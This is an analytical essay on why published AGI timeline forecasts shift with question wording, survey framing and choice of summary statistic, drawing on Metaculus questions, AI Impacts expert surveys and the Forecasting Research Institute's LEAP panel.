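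Suppose a capable system already exists, but each year there is only a 30% chance that someone will publish a qualifying test. The chance of one within two years is 51%, so a forecaster would put her median about two years away. If a year passes without a test, her median is still two years away, so her forecast date has moved a year later. A reader could mistake this for growing doubt about AI, when the forecaster has learned only that no one published a qualifying test that year. This could explain part of the weak question's later drift.

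Two Metaculus forecasts weakly suggest that forecasters did not expect Montezuma's Revenge to be what delayed the weak question. On 31 August 2025, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which asks about learning the game in under 30 minutes, had a median of 28 February 2026. The weak question's median was 19 April 2027, almost 14 months later, although it allows 200 times as much play. But only 61 people had answered the question about the game, compared with 1,674 for the weak question, and the two may define learning differently. The smaller group also put a quarter of its probability before 27 March 2025, which was already five months in the past, so some of its forecasts were probably out of date.

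A trader on Manifold asked the creator of the "weak AGI" market what would happen if nobody attempted the Loebner-style test. The creator said he would resolve it as "yes" if he believed that a system qualified and most industry experts agreed. He expected the technology to arrive in time but was betting on "no" because he doubted that the experts would recognise it, so his bet was more a forecast about expert opinion than about AI.

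In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Metaculus said it was "strongly considering" an annual event at which it would test the most general AI systems available. It would change the tasks every year and keep them secret beforehand so that developers couldn't train for them. One commenter worried that a well-publicised contest would encourage companies to chase higher scores and so speed up AI development. Metaculus agreed that it should think through the consequences first. New tasks each year would also make it harder to track changes in forecasts, because predictions about different years' events would not be comparable.

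### Whether the questions measure AGI

Some critics say the criteria are too weak. Every test except perhaps the Atari game is short, while most office jobs involve longer tasks. A system could chat convincingly, solve exam problems and write small programs, yet lose track of a three-week project. It could meet either question's criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs. A developer looking for attention could even train a model for the four tests and announce AGI after it passed.

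Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a bet on whether it will seem absurd to use the term AGI for the system that eventually resolves the strong question. The creator's rough standard is whether anything fundamental prevents the system from doing other things, such as running a company or developing medicines. Traders put the chance that the criteria would prove too weak at 76%, but there were so few of them that the figure is very weak evidence.

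Others object that the criteria are too strict. A system that could do every job performed at a computer would transform the economy, but the strong question would stay open if the system couldn't assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by leaving physical work out of its definition. A similar objection applies to the conversation tests. Companies train their chatbots to say that they are AI and to refuse certain requests, so a highly capable system might fail only because nobody had built a version that pretends to be human. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a hobbyist's test of an OpenAI agent that operates a computer, calls the weak question "resolved in spirit" and says the Atari requirement is keeping it open.

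Defenders of these questions reply that both complaints consider the tests one at a time. They argue that each test is narrow but the four have little in common, so a single system that passed them all would almost have to be general enough to do many other things. This is a good argument about a system built without the tests in mind, but a much weaker one about a system trained to pass them, which both questions allow. In practice, the argument also depends on the hardest test. If the weak question had asked only for conversation, common sense and mathematics, it might have resolved years ago, with a system that few people would call AGI.

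The two complaints are compatible, because the strong question can be both too easy as a test of long projects and too demanding about robots. Both are objections to treating its forecast date as the date of AGI. They matter less for measuring how forecasts have changed, because answers to a question that defines AGI poorly can still show a real change in opinion, as long as people keep answering the same question and answer it as written.

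### Fine print or title

Forecasters who follow the resolution criteria predict when one system will pass the four tests and somebody will confirm it, while those who follow the title predict when AI will be "general" in whatever sense they understand the word. Metaculus scores predictions against the official resolution, which gives people a reason to read the criteria. But the reward is years away, and guessing from the title takes less effort than looking up the state of Atari research.

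Some Metaculus users expect other forecasters to read the criteria and consider it a failure if they don't, while others think many forecasters go by a general feeling about AI. The gap between the weak and strong questions' dates doesn't show who is right, because the questions differ in both their titles and their tests. There is a small clue on the strong question's page, which lists "key factors" that might influence the forecast. In February 2026, the first one shown in Longterm Wiki's copy was about AI agents reliably completing chains of more than 50 steps. That is relevant to whether AI can do useful work, but it isn't one of the question's four tests.

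If many people follow the title, the series can change its meaning without any edit to the page. In 2020, someone might have pictured AGI as a machine that could hold a conversation and pass a college entrance exam. After watching chatbots do both, that person may now reserve the word for something that can run a business. Her date for "AGI" could stay at 2035 while her date for the machine she first pictured moved ten years earlier. In that case, the chart understates how far her expectations have shifted. It can also overstate the shift if companies persuade people to apply the word to less capable systems.

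People with these two habits also react differently to news. Brockman's announcement should affect the forecasts of people who follow the title, while those who follow the fine print would still want to know whether Astra had passed the tests. A published run through all 24 rooms should make the fine-print forecasts for the weak question much earlier and leave the title-based forecasts almost unchanged. Comparing forecasts before and after each kind of event would give only a rough idea of which habit dominates, because the launch of a new model changes people's view of what AI can do as well as how they use the word "AGI".

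## How the wording of expert surveys moves the date

Changing the definition in an expert survey can move the average date by decades. This happens even though respondents, unlike Metaculus users who forecast from a title alone, have the definition in front of them, usually in two or three sentences. The best evidence of this effect comes from the AI researcher surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. The team that ran them, led by the research group AI Impacts, gave different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups of respondents, so the effect of the wording can be measured.

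### All tasks and all occupations

Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which arrives when every occupation could be fully automated, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reproduces the full questions. The HLMI question includes instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Respondents who forecast FAOL read the same two instructions earlier in their set of questions.

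HLMI should not come long before FAOL. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. A consistent forecaster would therefore give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI in any given year, or nearly as high. But the researchers' average forecasts, which Grace and colleagues list for all three surveys, give FAOL a lower probability than HLMI.

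| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Different researchers answered the two questions (in 2023, 1,714 gave dates for HLMI and 774 for FAOL), so the gap could arise without any individual giving contradictory answers. But the survey team assigned the questions at random, and chance differences between the groups are very unlikely to produce a gap of more than sixty years in the same direction three times.

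Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and don't know what causes it. One of several possible explanations they offer is that only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people who expect a war or a collapse might give a later date for FAOL. This could explain part of the gap, but it would take a lot of expected disruption to explain all of it. Suppose the HLMI forecast would reach 80% by 2116. For disruption alone to lower the FAOL forecast to 50% in that year, respondents would have to expect it to prevent automation in three of every eight futures where automation would otherwise have happened.

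The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before dating FAOL, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of a job that seems very hard to automate, they may have given a later date for all jobs.

Respondents may also have read the two definitions differently. They might have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or taken FAOL to require that employers adopt the machines, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

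Physical work is probably not the main reason. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) breaks down the 2016 answers by the region where respondents studied as undergraduates. Those from North America expected HLMI in 74 years and the automation of AI researchers in about 124, while those from Asia expected them in 30 and 109 years. Both groups therefore expected machines to beat people at every task decades before machines could replace an AI researcher, whose work is mostly done at a computer. They expected surgeons, who work with their hands, to be automated much sooner, in 41 and 31 years. The 2023 respondents also tended to name desk jobs as the last to be automated. Computer and mathematical occupations received the most answers (91), followed by the sciences (77).

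In these answers, the gap also appears for a single occupation, so it doesn't depend on the word "all". Perhaps "task" makes AI researchers think of the short, well-defined problems on which they test their systems, while "occupation" makes them think of everything a colleague does in a year. If so, many of them gave a date for something easier than HLMI as defined. No version of the survey has tested this guess.

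A later analysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast. There is a good case for this if the two questions are about the same event and nobody knows which wording is better. Combining the existing answers also moves the 2023 survey's 50% date later than 2047, so a combined date is comparable with earlier surveys only if their answers are combined in the same way.

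### Naming a year or naming a probability

In a second experiment in the AI Impacts surveys, half the respondents receive probabilities and name years, while the other half receive three periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and name probabilities. The team calls the first version "fixed-probabilities" and the second "fixed-years". It assigned the versions at random and, to limit confusion, kept each respondent on the same one throughout the survey.

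Both versions ask for points on the same curve. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should give that answer whether the question supplies the 50% or the 20 years. But in 2023, the fixed-years group put HLMI 34 years away, twice the other group's 17. Unlike the HLMI and FAOL questions, these two versions define the event identically, so the difference can't come from respondents having different events in mind and is a framing effect in the strict sense.

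The effect also appeared in earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues analyzed the 2016 answers and estimated a coefficient of −0.34 for the fixed-probabilities version, on a logarithmic scale. Since e^−0.34 is about 0.71, respondents who saw that version gave periods roughly 29% shorter than the others did. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a similar analysis of the 2019 survey and describes the periods as 57% shorter, but its coefficient of −0.570 implies that they were about 57% as long, or 43% shorter.

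The effect has the same direction in all three years, but these percentages don't show that it grew between 2016 and 2023, because the methods differ. The 2016 and 2019 estimates compare individuals after adjusting for characteristics such as where they studied, while the 2023 figures compare the average curves of two groups.

The cause of this effect is also unknown, but one possible contributor is the way the survey obtains 50% dates. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities group state their own 50% date, but for the fixed-years group the survey team may have to estimate it by fitting a curve to each person's answers. For example, if someone gives HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 40% within 40, her 50% date lies beyond the last period in the question and depends on the fitted curve. The periods may also influence people by suggesting what counts as soon or late.

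The HLMI question stops at 40 years, while the others go up to 50. This was a mistake in an earlier survey, and the team repeated it in 2023 to keep the surveys comparable. That was sensible, because correcting the question could have moved the forecast date for reasons unrelated to AI.

### When the effect of wording cancels out

A biased question can still measure change accurately, much as a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high can show that someone has lost five. Let D(w, t) be the date that respondents give at time t to a question with wording w. In the simplest case,

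D(w, t) = B(t) + E(w),

where B(t) is the date they would give without any effect from the wording, and E(w) is the number of years that the wording adds or takes away. If a survey team uses the same wording in 2016 and 2023, E(w) cancels out:

D(w, 2023) − D(w, 2016) = B(2023) − B(2016).

If the team uses wording w in 2016 and wording v in 2023, the apparent change also includes E(v) − E(w). A gap as large as the one between HLMI and FAOL can easily exceed any change in opinion. Comparing the 2016 date for FAOL with the 2023 date for HLMI would show a fall of 91 years, from 2138 to 2047, though neither question's date fell by more than 22 years. Comparing the 2022 date for HLMI with the 2023 date for FAOL would show a rise of 56 years, even though both dates moved earlier between those surveys.

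The effect of wording cancels out completely between surveys only if it adds the same number of years in each. In these surveys, it seems closer to multiplying the number of years until the forecast date. FAOL was nearly three times as far away as HLMI in the 2016 survey and nearly four times as far in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Within each survey, the ratio was roughly similar at the 10% and 50% levels, although the gap in years was far larger at 50%.

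If wording multiplies the time remaining, two groups can change their minds equally and still report different changes in years. Suppose the groups that gave 17 and 34 years both come to expect HLMI in half the time. Their answers fall to 8.5 and 17 years, a drop of 8.5 years for one group and 17 for the other. A change measured with a single wording is therefore better evidence of the direction of a shift than of its exact size in years.

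Sometimes a forecast changes by more than framing can explain, even if the exact size of the framing effect is unknown. Grace and colleagues point out that the 2022 survey reported 37 years for both versions of the question combined, and that the longer of the two 2023 answers was 34 years. The time remaining would therefore have fallen even if everyone in 2023 had received the version that produces later dates.

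### The rewording in 2019

Surveys by different teams often define the event differently. In 2016, Grace and colleagues based HLMI on an earlier survey's definition, a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", but deliberately made theirs more demanding. They noted that surveys with easier definitions should give earlier dates, other things being equal. *Forecasting AI Progress* counts 19 surveys going back to 1972. Most of their average dates fell between 2035 and 2050, but since 2016 most have fallen between 2040 and 2070. Harder definitions may explain some of that move toward later dates.

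Baobao Zhang and colleagues changed the definition again in their 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They kept the initials HLMI but made them stand for "human-level machine intelligence". Their new respondents estimated when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

| | 2016 question | 2019 question | Likely effect on the date |
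|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Every task | Over 90% of the tasks in a database of current occupations | Earlier |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than the median paid worker in 2019 | Earlier, or none |
| Cost | Cheaper than human workers | Not mentioned | Earlier |
| Disruption to science | Assume no major disruption | Not mentioned | Later |
| Adoption | Respondents should ignore it | Not mentioned | Later, or none |

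The average 50% date was 2060. The team had also changed how it combined individual forecasts. The 2016 survey averaged respondents' probabilities for each year, while the new method took the median of the numbers that define each respondent's curve. To compare the two surveys, the team applied the new method to the 2016 answers and got 2058, then described the small difference as a sign of stable opinion. However, the two surveys still used different definitions.

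In the notation above, the move from 2058 to 2060 equals the change in opinion plus E(v) − E(w). If the new definition was easier overall, as most of the changes in the table suggest, E(v) − E(w) is negative and opinion must have moved later by more than two years. For example, if the easier definition alone brought the date forward by ten years, the researchers' answer to the original question would have moved about twelve years later. The returning group, who answered the old wording, did give later dates, but the difference was not statistically significant. The similar dates in 2016 and 2019 are therefore weak evidence that opinion was stable, because the easier question could have offset a move toward later dates.

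The longest period in the fixed-years version also increased from 40 to 50 years for everyone except the returning group. The effect is unclear.

The team could interpret changes in the forecasts more easily for narrower milestones, such as writing a best-selling novel, because it knew which way the new wording should move the dates. In 2016, respondents said when a milestone would be *feasible*, meaning that a leading lab could reach it within a year if it tried. In 2019, they said when someone would achieve it and make it public. This can't happen before the milestone is feasible, so the new wording should have produced later dates. But the dates for 13 of 18 milestones moved earlier, and the date for the best-selling novel moved by about 25 years. *Forecasting AI Progress* argues that such a move must reflect a change in beliefs.

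This is a good way to get information from mismatched questions, but the conclusion is less certain than the paper claims. For milestones, the fixed-years version used periods of 10, 20 and 50 years in 2016 but 1, 5 and 10 years in 2019. The shorter periods may have encouraged people to think about the near future, and nobody measured their effect. The statistical tests also gave conflicting results on whether the milestone forecasts as a whole had changed significantly.

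A survey team that wants to improve a question can avoid these problems by giving half its respondents the old wording and half the new. The difference between the two halves' answers estimates E(v) − E(w), which the team can subtract from any comparison with earlier rounds. AI Impacts did this in 2023 for a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research. It added an example about bias to the definition of safety research, found no significant difference between the two versions across 1,329 answers, and combined the results. The 2060 date would be much easier to interpret if Zhang's team had randomly assigned both definitions of HLMI to its new respondents. The returning group can't replace that comparison, because it was small and its members had chosen to answer twice.

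### LEAP and the slowest future on offer

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, uses the institute's own definition of AGI. Unlike HLMI, that definition excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost up to five times as much as a person, but it compares the machine with a 90th-percentile professional. LEAP's dates therefore can't extend the HLMI series, even if some of the same researchers answer both surveys.

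LEAP's most disputed question, in its first survey, gave panel members descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 instead of asking them for a date. The descriptions covered what AI would be able to do cheaply and reliably, whether or not anyone used it. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, write a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and resolve most customer complaints. Robots in some homes could load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help.

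One critic argued that this was a strange choice for the slowest scenario because it described something close to AGI. People who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario to choose. The critic also noted that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032, although that is a higher standard than a slow robot that sometimes needs help. The critic worried that the three scenarios would make rapid progress seem normal and push people's answers upward.

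One of the LEAP report's authors, speaking personally, replied that the question asked which scenario would *best match* reality, so someone who expected little progress could choose the slow scenario as the closest of the three. The author also said that people disagree widely about what AI can already do, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened. A longer list of scenarios would have covered more possibilities but made the survey more tiring, and LEAP asks many other questions.

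This reply addresses the complaint that some people had no valid answer, but it doesn't show that the choice of scenarios had no influence. A panel member who is unsure what to expect may reasonably assume that the middle option is roughly what informed people think. The critic had put the chance of AI reaching even the slow scenario's capabilities by 2030 below one in a thousand, which now looks far too low, at least for the software tasks. But even a scenario that turns out to be realistic can have influenced people's answers when they first read it.

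The only way to find out how much the choice of scenario affects the answers is to show different scenarios to randomly chosen groups. Similarly, the HLMI answers alone could not have revealed the gap between HLMI and FAOL. The critic also cited a study in which, according to Grace and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The LEAP author reasonably thought this reflected the particular difficulty of estimating very small probabilities, and said that LEAP was running its own tests of framing.

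The other criticism concerned how the institute summarised the answers. It originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, and an expected share of votes is different from a probability. Suppose a panel member sees a 10% chance of extremely fast progress, in which case 80% of the panel would choose "rapid". Otherwise, she expects 20% of them to choose it anyway, because people judge progress differently. Her expected share is

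0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 20% = 26%,

although she thinks extremely fast progress has only a 10% chance. Someone else could also answer 26% because he is certain that progress will be moderate and that about a quarter of the panel will disagree with him. The two answers would match the probability of rapid progress only if the whole panel were sure to agree about what had happened.

The author first defended reporting the answers as probabilities. Asking people to predict a group's later judgement is an established method, and it lets the institute reward accurate forecasts on questions that have no objective answer. However, the author agreed to add the words "best matching". After further criticism, including from a forum user called titotal, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both its report and the announcement of the panel. In the corrected report, the average expert expects 23%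 of LEAP panelists to say that the state of AI is closest to the rapid scenario.

The correction left the 23% figure unchanged, but it affects which later figures can be compared with it. If a future survey asked directly for the probability of rapid progress and got 35%, the 12-point rise could come entirely from the change of question. Even if a survey repeated the original wording, the wording's effect might change, because the scenarios describe fixed abilities while AI continues to improve. A scenario that seemed remarkably advanced in 2025 may seem modest a few years later, which could change how it influences the other answers.

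## Median, mean and mode in reported forecasts

Even when a survey team repeats a question word for word, the date it publishes depends on whether it summarises the hundreds of answers by their median, mean or mode. These differ because AGI forecasts are skewed. Nobody can expect AGI to arrive in the past, but some people expect it in a century or more, so the distribution has a long late tail.

Suppose five forecasters name 2030, 2035, 2050, 2080 and 2150. Their median is 2050 and their mean is 2069.

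| What changes | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2050 | 2069 |
| The middle forecaster moves from 2050 to 2036 | 2036 | 2066 |
| The last forecaster moves from 2150 to 2100 | 2050 | 2059 |

When only the middle of the five forecasters revises their date, the median falls by 14 years and the mean by less than three. When the forecaster with the latest date makes a much larger revision, the mean falls by ten years and the median doesn't change. The median depends only on the middle of the group, so one revision can move it a long way when few other forecasts are nearby. In a survey of a thousand people, more forecasts lie near the median, so one person can't shift it far.

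The mean works badly for large surveys because a few people give enormous numbers. Tom Adamczewski tabulated the raw answers to the 2023 researcher survey for AI Impacts. Among respondents who gave a number of years, the median time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, and the mean was 1,310. For FAOL, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. Roughly 850 people gave a number of years for HLMI, so a single answer of a million years would add nearly 1,200 years to the mean.

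### The most likely year

One person's forecast can be just as lopsided. The AI Impacts team describes individual forecasts with a gamma distribution, a curve with a long tail to the right. Two numbers determine it, a shape k and a scale θ. When k is greater than 1, the curve has a peak, and

mode = (k − 1)θ and mean = kθ,

with the median in between.

For a forecaster in 2026 whose curve has k = 2 and θ = 12 years, the mode is 2038, the median is 2046 and the mean is 2050. She assigns only a 26% chance to AGI having arrived by 2038, her most likely year.

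The mode can also stay the same when the rest of the forecast changes. If she reads a discouraging paper the same week and her curve changes to k = 1.5 and θ = 24, her mode is still 2038, but her median is now 2054 and her mean is 2062.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists modes and medians separately, partly because several newspapers had compared the team's old mode with a less familiar statistic from its new model, the "arrival date with median parameters". This is the date the model gives when each of its many uncertain inputs is set to its median. It can be quite different from the median of the distribution produced by running the model many times with randomly drawn inputs.

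The median of a model's output can differ greatly from the result of running the model on median inputs. In a simple example, AGI requires two stages of work, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking two years and a 40% chance of taking twelve. The median for each stage is two years, so a model with median inputs gives a total of four years. But the chance that both stages take two years is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and the median total is 14 years. If a team published the first figure one year and the second the next, its forecast would appear to lengthen by ten years.

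### Combining many forecasts

To get the 2047 date for HLMI, AI Impacts fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's answers, then averaged the curves' probabilities for each year.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead reports the median expert's answer, and Metaculus uses a weighted median. These methods can produce very different dates from the same group's forecasts. In the table, three people forecast when AGI will arrive, and the first is certain it will be by 2040.

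| | Probability by 2040 | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 100% | 2030 |
| Second forecaster | 30% | 2060 |
| Third forecaster | 20% | 2070 |
| Average of the curves | 50% | 2040 |
| Median of the three | 30% | 2060 |
| Mean of the three dates | | 2053 |

The average curve reaches 50% in 2040 because the first forecaster contributes 33 points and the other two together contribute the remaining 17. If the second forecaster moved her 50% date to 2050 but kept her 30% for 2040, the median date would move ten years earlier, but the average curve would still reach 50% in 2040.

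A median gives the same result whether it combines probabilities or years. If at least half the group gives AGI at least a 50% chance by 2060, then at least half has a 50% date of 2060 or earlier, and vice versa. The same holds for any other percentage. Means can give different results, such as 2040 and 2053 in the table.

The word "median" can therefore refer to either the 50% point of the average curve or the median respondent's answer. Sarma and colleagues call 2047 a "median estimate", which is correct only in the first sense. For respondents who named years, the average curve reached 50% after 17 years, while their median answer was 20. For those who gave probabilities, the average curve reached 50% after 34 years, while the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance at 40 years. In both groups, the average curve reached 50% earlier, probably because a minority with very short forecasts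 added a lot of probability in the first few decades.

### Reanalysing the 2023 survey

In his 2024 report, Adamczewski instead pooled the 2023 answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions and took the median of the individual curves. He also replaced the gamma distribution with more flexible curves that match all three of a respondent's answers. A gamma distribution can match two of them exactly, but usually not the third.

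| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The survey team had published 2116 as the 50% date for FAOL. It is unclear why his version is six years earlier.)

Adamczewski's 50% date was 26 years later than the usual HLMI headline, though he used the same survey answers. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum shared the results under the title *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*. But most of the difference comes from including FAOL, whose later dates the survey team had already published. When Adamczewski kept the two questions separate, his methods gave 50% dates very similar to the originals.

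The curve-fitting made little difference either, which is surprising given how poor some of the fits were. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the gamma curve fitted to their answers gave 99.98%. Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why such errors have so little effect on the group result, though he notes that most of the fits were acceptable.

Taking the median had a larger effect on the early and late dates. For HLMI, FAOL and the four individual occupations he examined, the median curve started below the average curve and later overtook it, so the median moved the early dates later and the late dates earlier. This is how the pooled 80% date can be 2103 even though averaging gives a later date for each question separately.

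The median can also be unstable when a group is divided. Many respondents gave FAOL a probability near zero for 2080 and 2100, while another large cluster gave it a probability near 100%. If 55 people out of 100 say 0% and 45 say 100%, the mean is 45% and the median is 0%. If ten people then change their answer from 0% to 100%, the mean rises to 55% and the median to 100%.

Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. This method converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n forecasters' odds together and takes the nth root. If one forecaster's probability falls from 1% to 0.1% while another's stays at 10%, the combined probability falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%, but the ordinary average only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%.

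This method suits people who choose extreme numbers carefully, but it fails on the survey. In nearly every year, some respondents' curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and one such forecast is enough to move the result to that extreme. Capping the extremes avoids this problem, but the result then depends heavily on the cap. The method can work on other collections of forecasts. Atkinson used it to recombine the individual answers behind an existing AGI forecast and got a 50% date of 2043, and he describes his results as similar to those of the original method.

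He is more confident about pooling HLMI and FAOL, though only moderately. One objection is that answers to the two questions differ so much that a combined date represents nobody's view. He replies that the survey team already combines answers from respondents who named years with answers from those who gave probabilities, and these also differ greatly. This is a fair point about consistency, but separate dates are more useful for tracking change, because a pooled date could become 20 years earlier without showing which question's answers had changed.

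He is most confident that summaries should show how much respondents disagree. In his pooled analysis, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Earlier charts showed a much narrower band around the average curve. That band showed how precisely the average had been estimated, and the estimate can be precise even when respondents disagree widely.

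A change in how answers are summarized could also create or hide a shift between surveys. Portfolio gives 2042 as the HLMI date from the December 2024 survey, five years earlier than the date from the 2023 survey. A change of method could produce a difference of about that size, since the average curve and the median respondent in the 2023 answers were three years apart in one group and six in the other.

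### Dates that assume AGI will arrive

Some published medians leave out the possibility that AGI never arrives or arrives very late. In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of its panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen, assuming that it does. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050.

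The 2050 date is a conditional median, a median that assumes the event happens. To include the other cases, let P be the probability of the event before 2100 and G(t) the probability that it has happened by year t, assuming it happens before 2100. The overall probability by year t is then

F(t) = P × G(t).

| Year | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
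| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Combined into one distribution, these answers give only a 40% chance by 2050. The overall median is the year in which G(t) reaches 0.50/0.80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median would be around 2057. If P were below 50%, there would be no overall median before 2100, but the institute could still report a conditional one.

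A conditional median can even move earlier when AGI becomes less likely. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 and another 40% between then and 2100 has a conditional median of 2050. If she decides that half of the later arrivals will never happen, her total probability of AGI falls from 80% to 60%. The 40% by 2050 is now two-thirds of that total, so her conditional median moves earlier than 2050, even though she doesn't think AGI is more likely by any date.

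The overall median of 2057 is an approximation because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers, and the expert who gave the middle probability may not have given the middle date. For example, three experts might give probabilities of 100%, 80% and 50% that AGI arrives before 2100. Their probabilities that it arrives by 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, might be 30%, 50% and 90%, in any order. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. The table shows the results of pairing the experts' answers in different ways.

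| Who gives which answers | Overall chances by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 100% with 30%, 80% with 90%, 50% with 50% | 30%, 72%, 25% | 30% |
| 100% with 90%, 80% with 50%, 50% with 30% | 90%, 40%, 15% | 40% |
| 100% with 50%, 80% with 90%, 50% with 30% | 50%, 72%, 15% | 50% |

The institute could settle this by multiplying each expert's own answers and reporting the median of the results.

Comparing a conditional median with an unconditional one can exaggerate a change. Superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament, which Hadshar describes in a post written with the institute, gave AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. If the probability rose steadily between those years, their unconditional median was about 2077. In 2026 the institute's superforecasters gave a conditional median of 2047, apparently 30 years earlier. On the same assumption, the conditional median in 2022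 would have been about 2066, so 11 of the 30 years come from the change of statistic. The remaining 19 may not all reflect a change of opinion, because the 2022 tournament can't have used the 2026 definition of AGI, which refers to workers' performance in 2025.

### Why the 10% and 25% dates matter

A 50% date leaves out information that many readers need. Two groups could both have a median of 2047 while one gives AGI a 10% chance by 2027 and the other doesn't reach 10% until 2040. A government deciding whether to prepare now would want to know which group's forecast it was using. Adamczewski recommends reporting at least two points on the survey's curve, such as the 20% and 80% dates, rather than a single year.

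Reports that use a percentile earlier than the median need to label it clearly. 80,000 Hours cites superforecasters who in 2022 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. As far as the different definitions allow a comparison, they expected AGI later than the researchers in the 2022 survey, who gave a 10% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2060. A straight line between those two points puts the researchers' 25% date at around 2041. Comparing 2048 with 2060 without stating the percentiles can make the superforecasters' forecast look earlier than the researchers'.

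The percentile also affects the apparent size of a change. If the earlier forecaster with k = 2 and θ = 12 shortens all her expected waiting times by a quarter, her scale θ falls from 12 years to 9.

| Percentile | Years away before | Years away after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 | 4.8 | 1.6 years |
| 25% | 11.5 | 8.7 | 2.9 years |
| 50% | 20.1 | 15.1 | 5.0 years |
| 90% | 46.7 | 35.0 | 11.7 years |

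The forecaster has changed her mind once, but the reported shift could be anything from under two years to nearly twelve, depending on which statistic is reported. The 10% date can't move much earlier because it is already close to the present. Late percentiles can move a lot, but they depend on the part of the distribution people know least about.

For small changes, the shift in a forecast date is roughly the change in probability divided by the slope of the cumulative probability curve at that point. Where the curve is almost flat, a modest change in probability moves the date by many years. In 2018, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. The AI Futures Project later inferred medians of about 2070 and 2050 from those figures, warning that both were guesses. On that reading, a rise of 10 percentage points moved the median 20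 years earlier. If we instead assume that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't already, the medians are about 2061 and 2047, a fall of only 14 years.

Eli Lifland's forecasts from around the same period include both kinds of figure. In 2021 he gave slightly over a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060. By July 2022 he gave about a 20% chance by 2036, with a median of about 2050. His median had therefore moved about ten years earlier. Linear interpolation between his 2021 figures puts his original 20% date at about 2042, so that date had moved about six years earlier.

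In the researcher surveys, the direction of the change can depend on which percentile is compared. Between 2016 and 2023, the 50% date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, while the 10% date moved two years later, from 2025 to 2027.

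## Calendar dates and years remaining

The forecast date is the calendar year that a forecast names, and years remaining is that date minus the year someone made the forecast. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the 10% date for HLMI moved later, from 2025 to 2027, but the years remaining fell from nine to four.

Suppose a forecast at time t₁ gives the date D₁, and a forecast at a later time t₂ gives D₂. Then

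(D₁ − t₁) − (D₂ − t₂) = (D₁ − D₂) + (t₂ − t₁).

The fall in years remaining therefore equals the time that passed between the forecasts plus the number of years the date moved earlier. If the date moved later, that number is negative.

### Eight years shorter or one year earlier

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) put HLMI 37 years away, in 2059. The 2016 survey had put it 45 years away, in 2061. AI Impacts correctly described the timeline as "about eight years shorter", but six of those years had passed between the surveys, and the forecast date had moved only two years earlier.

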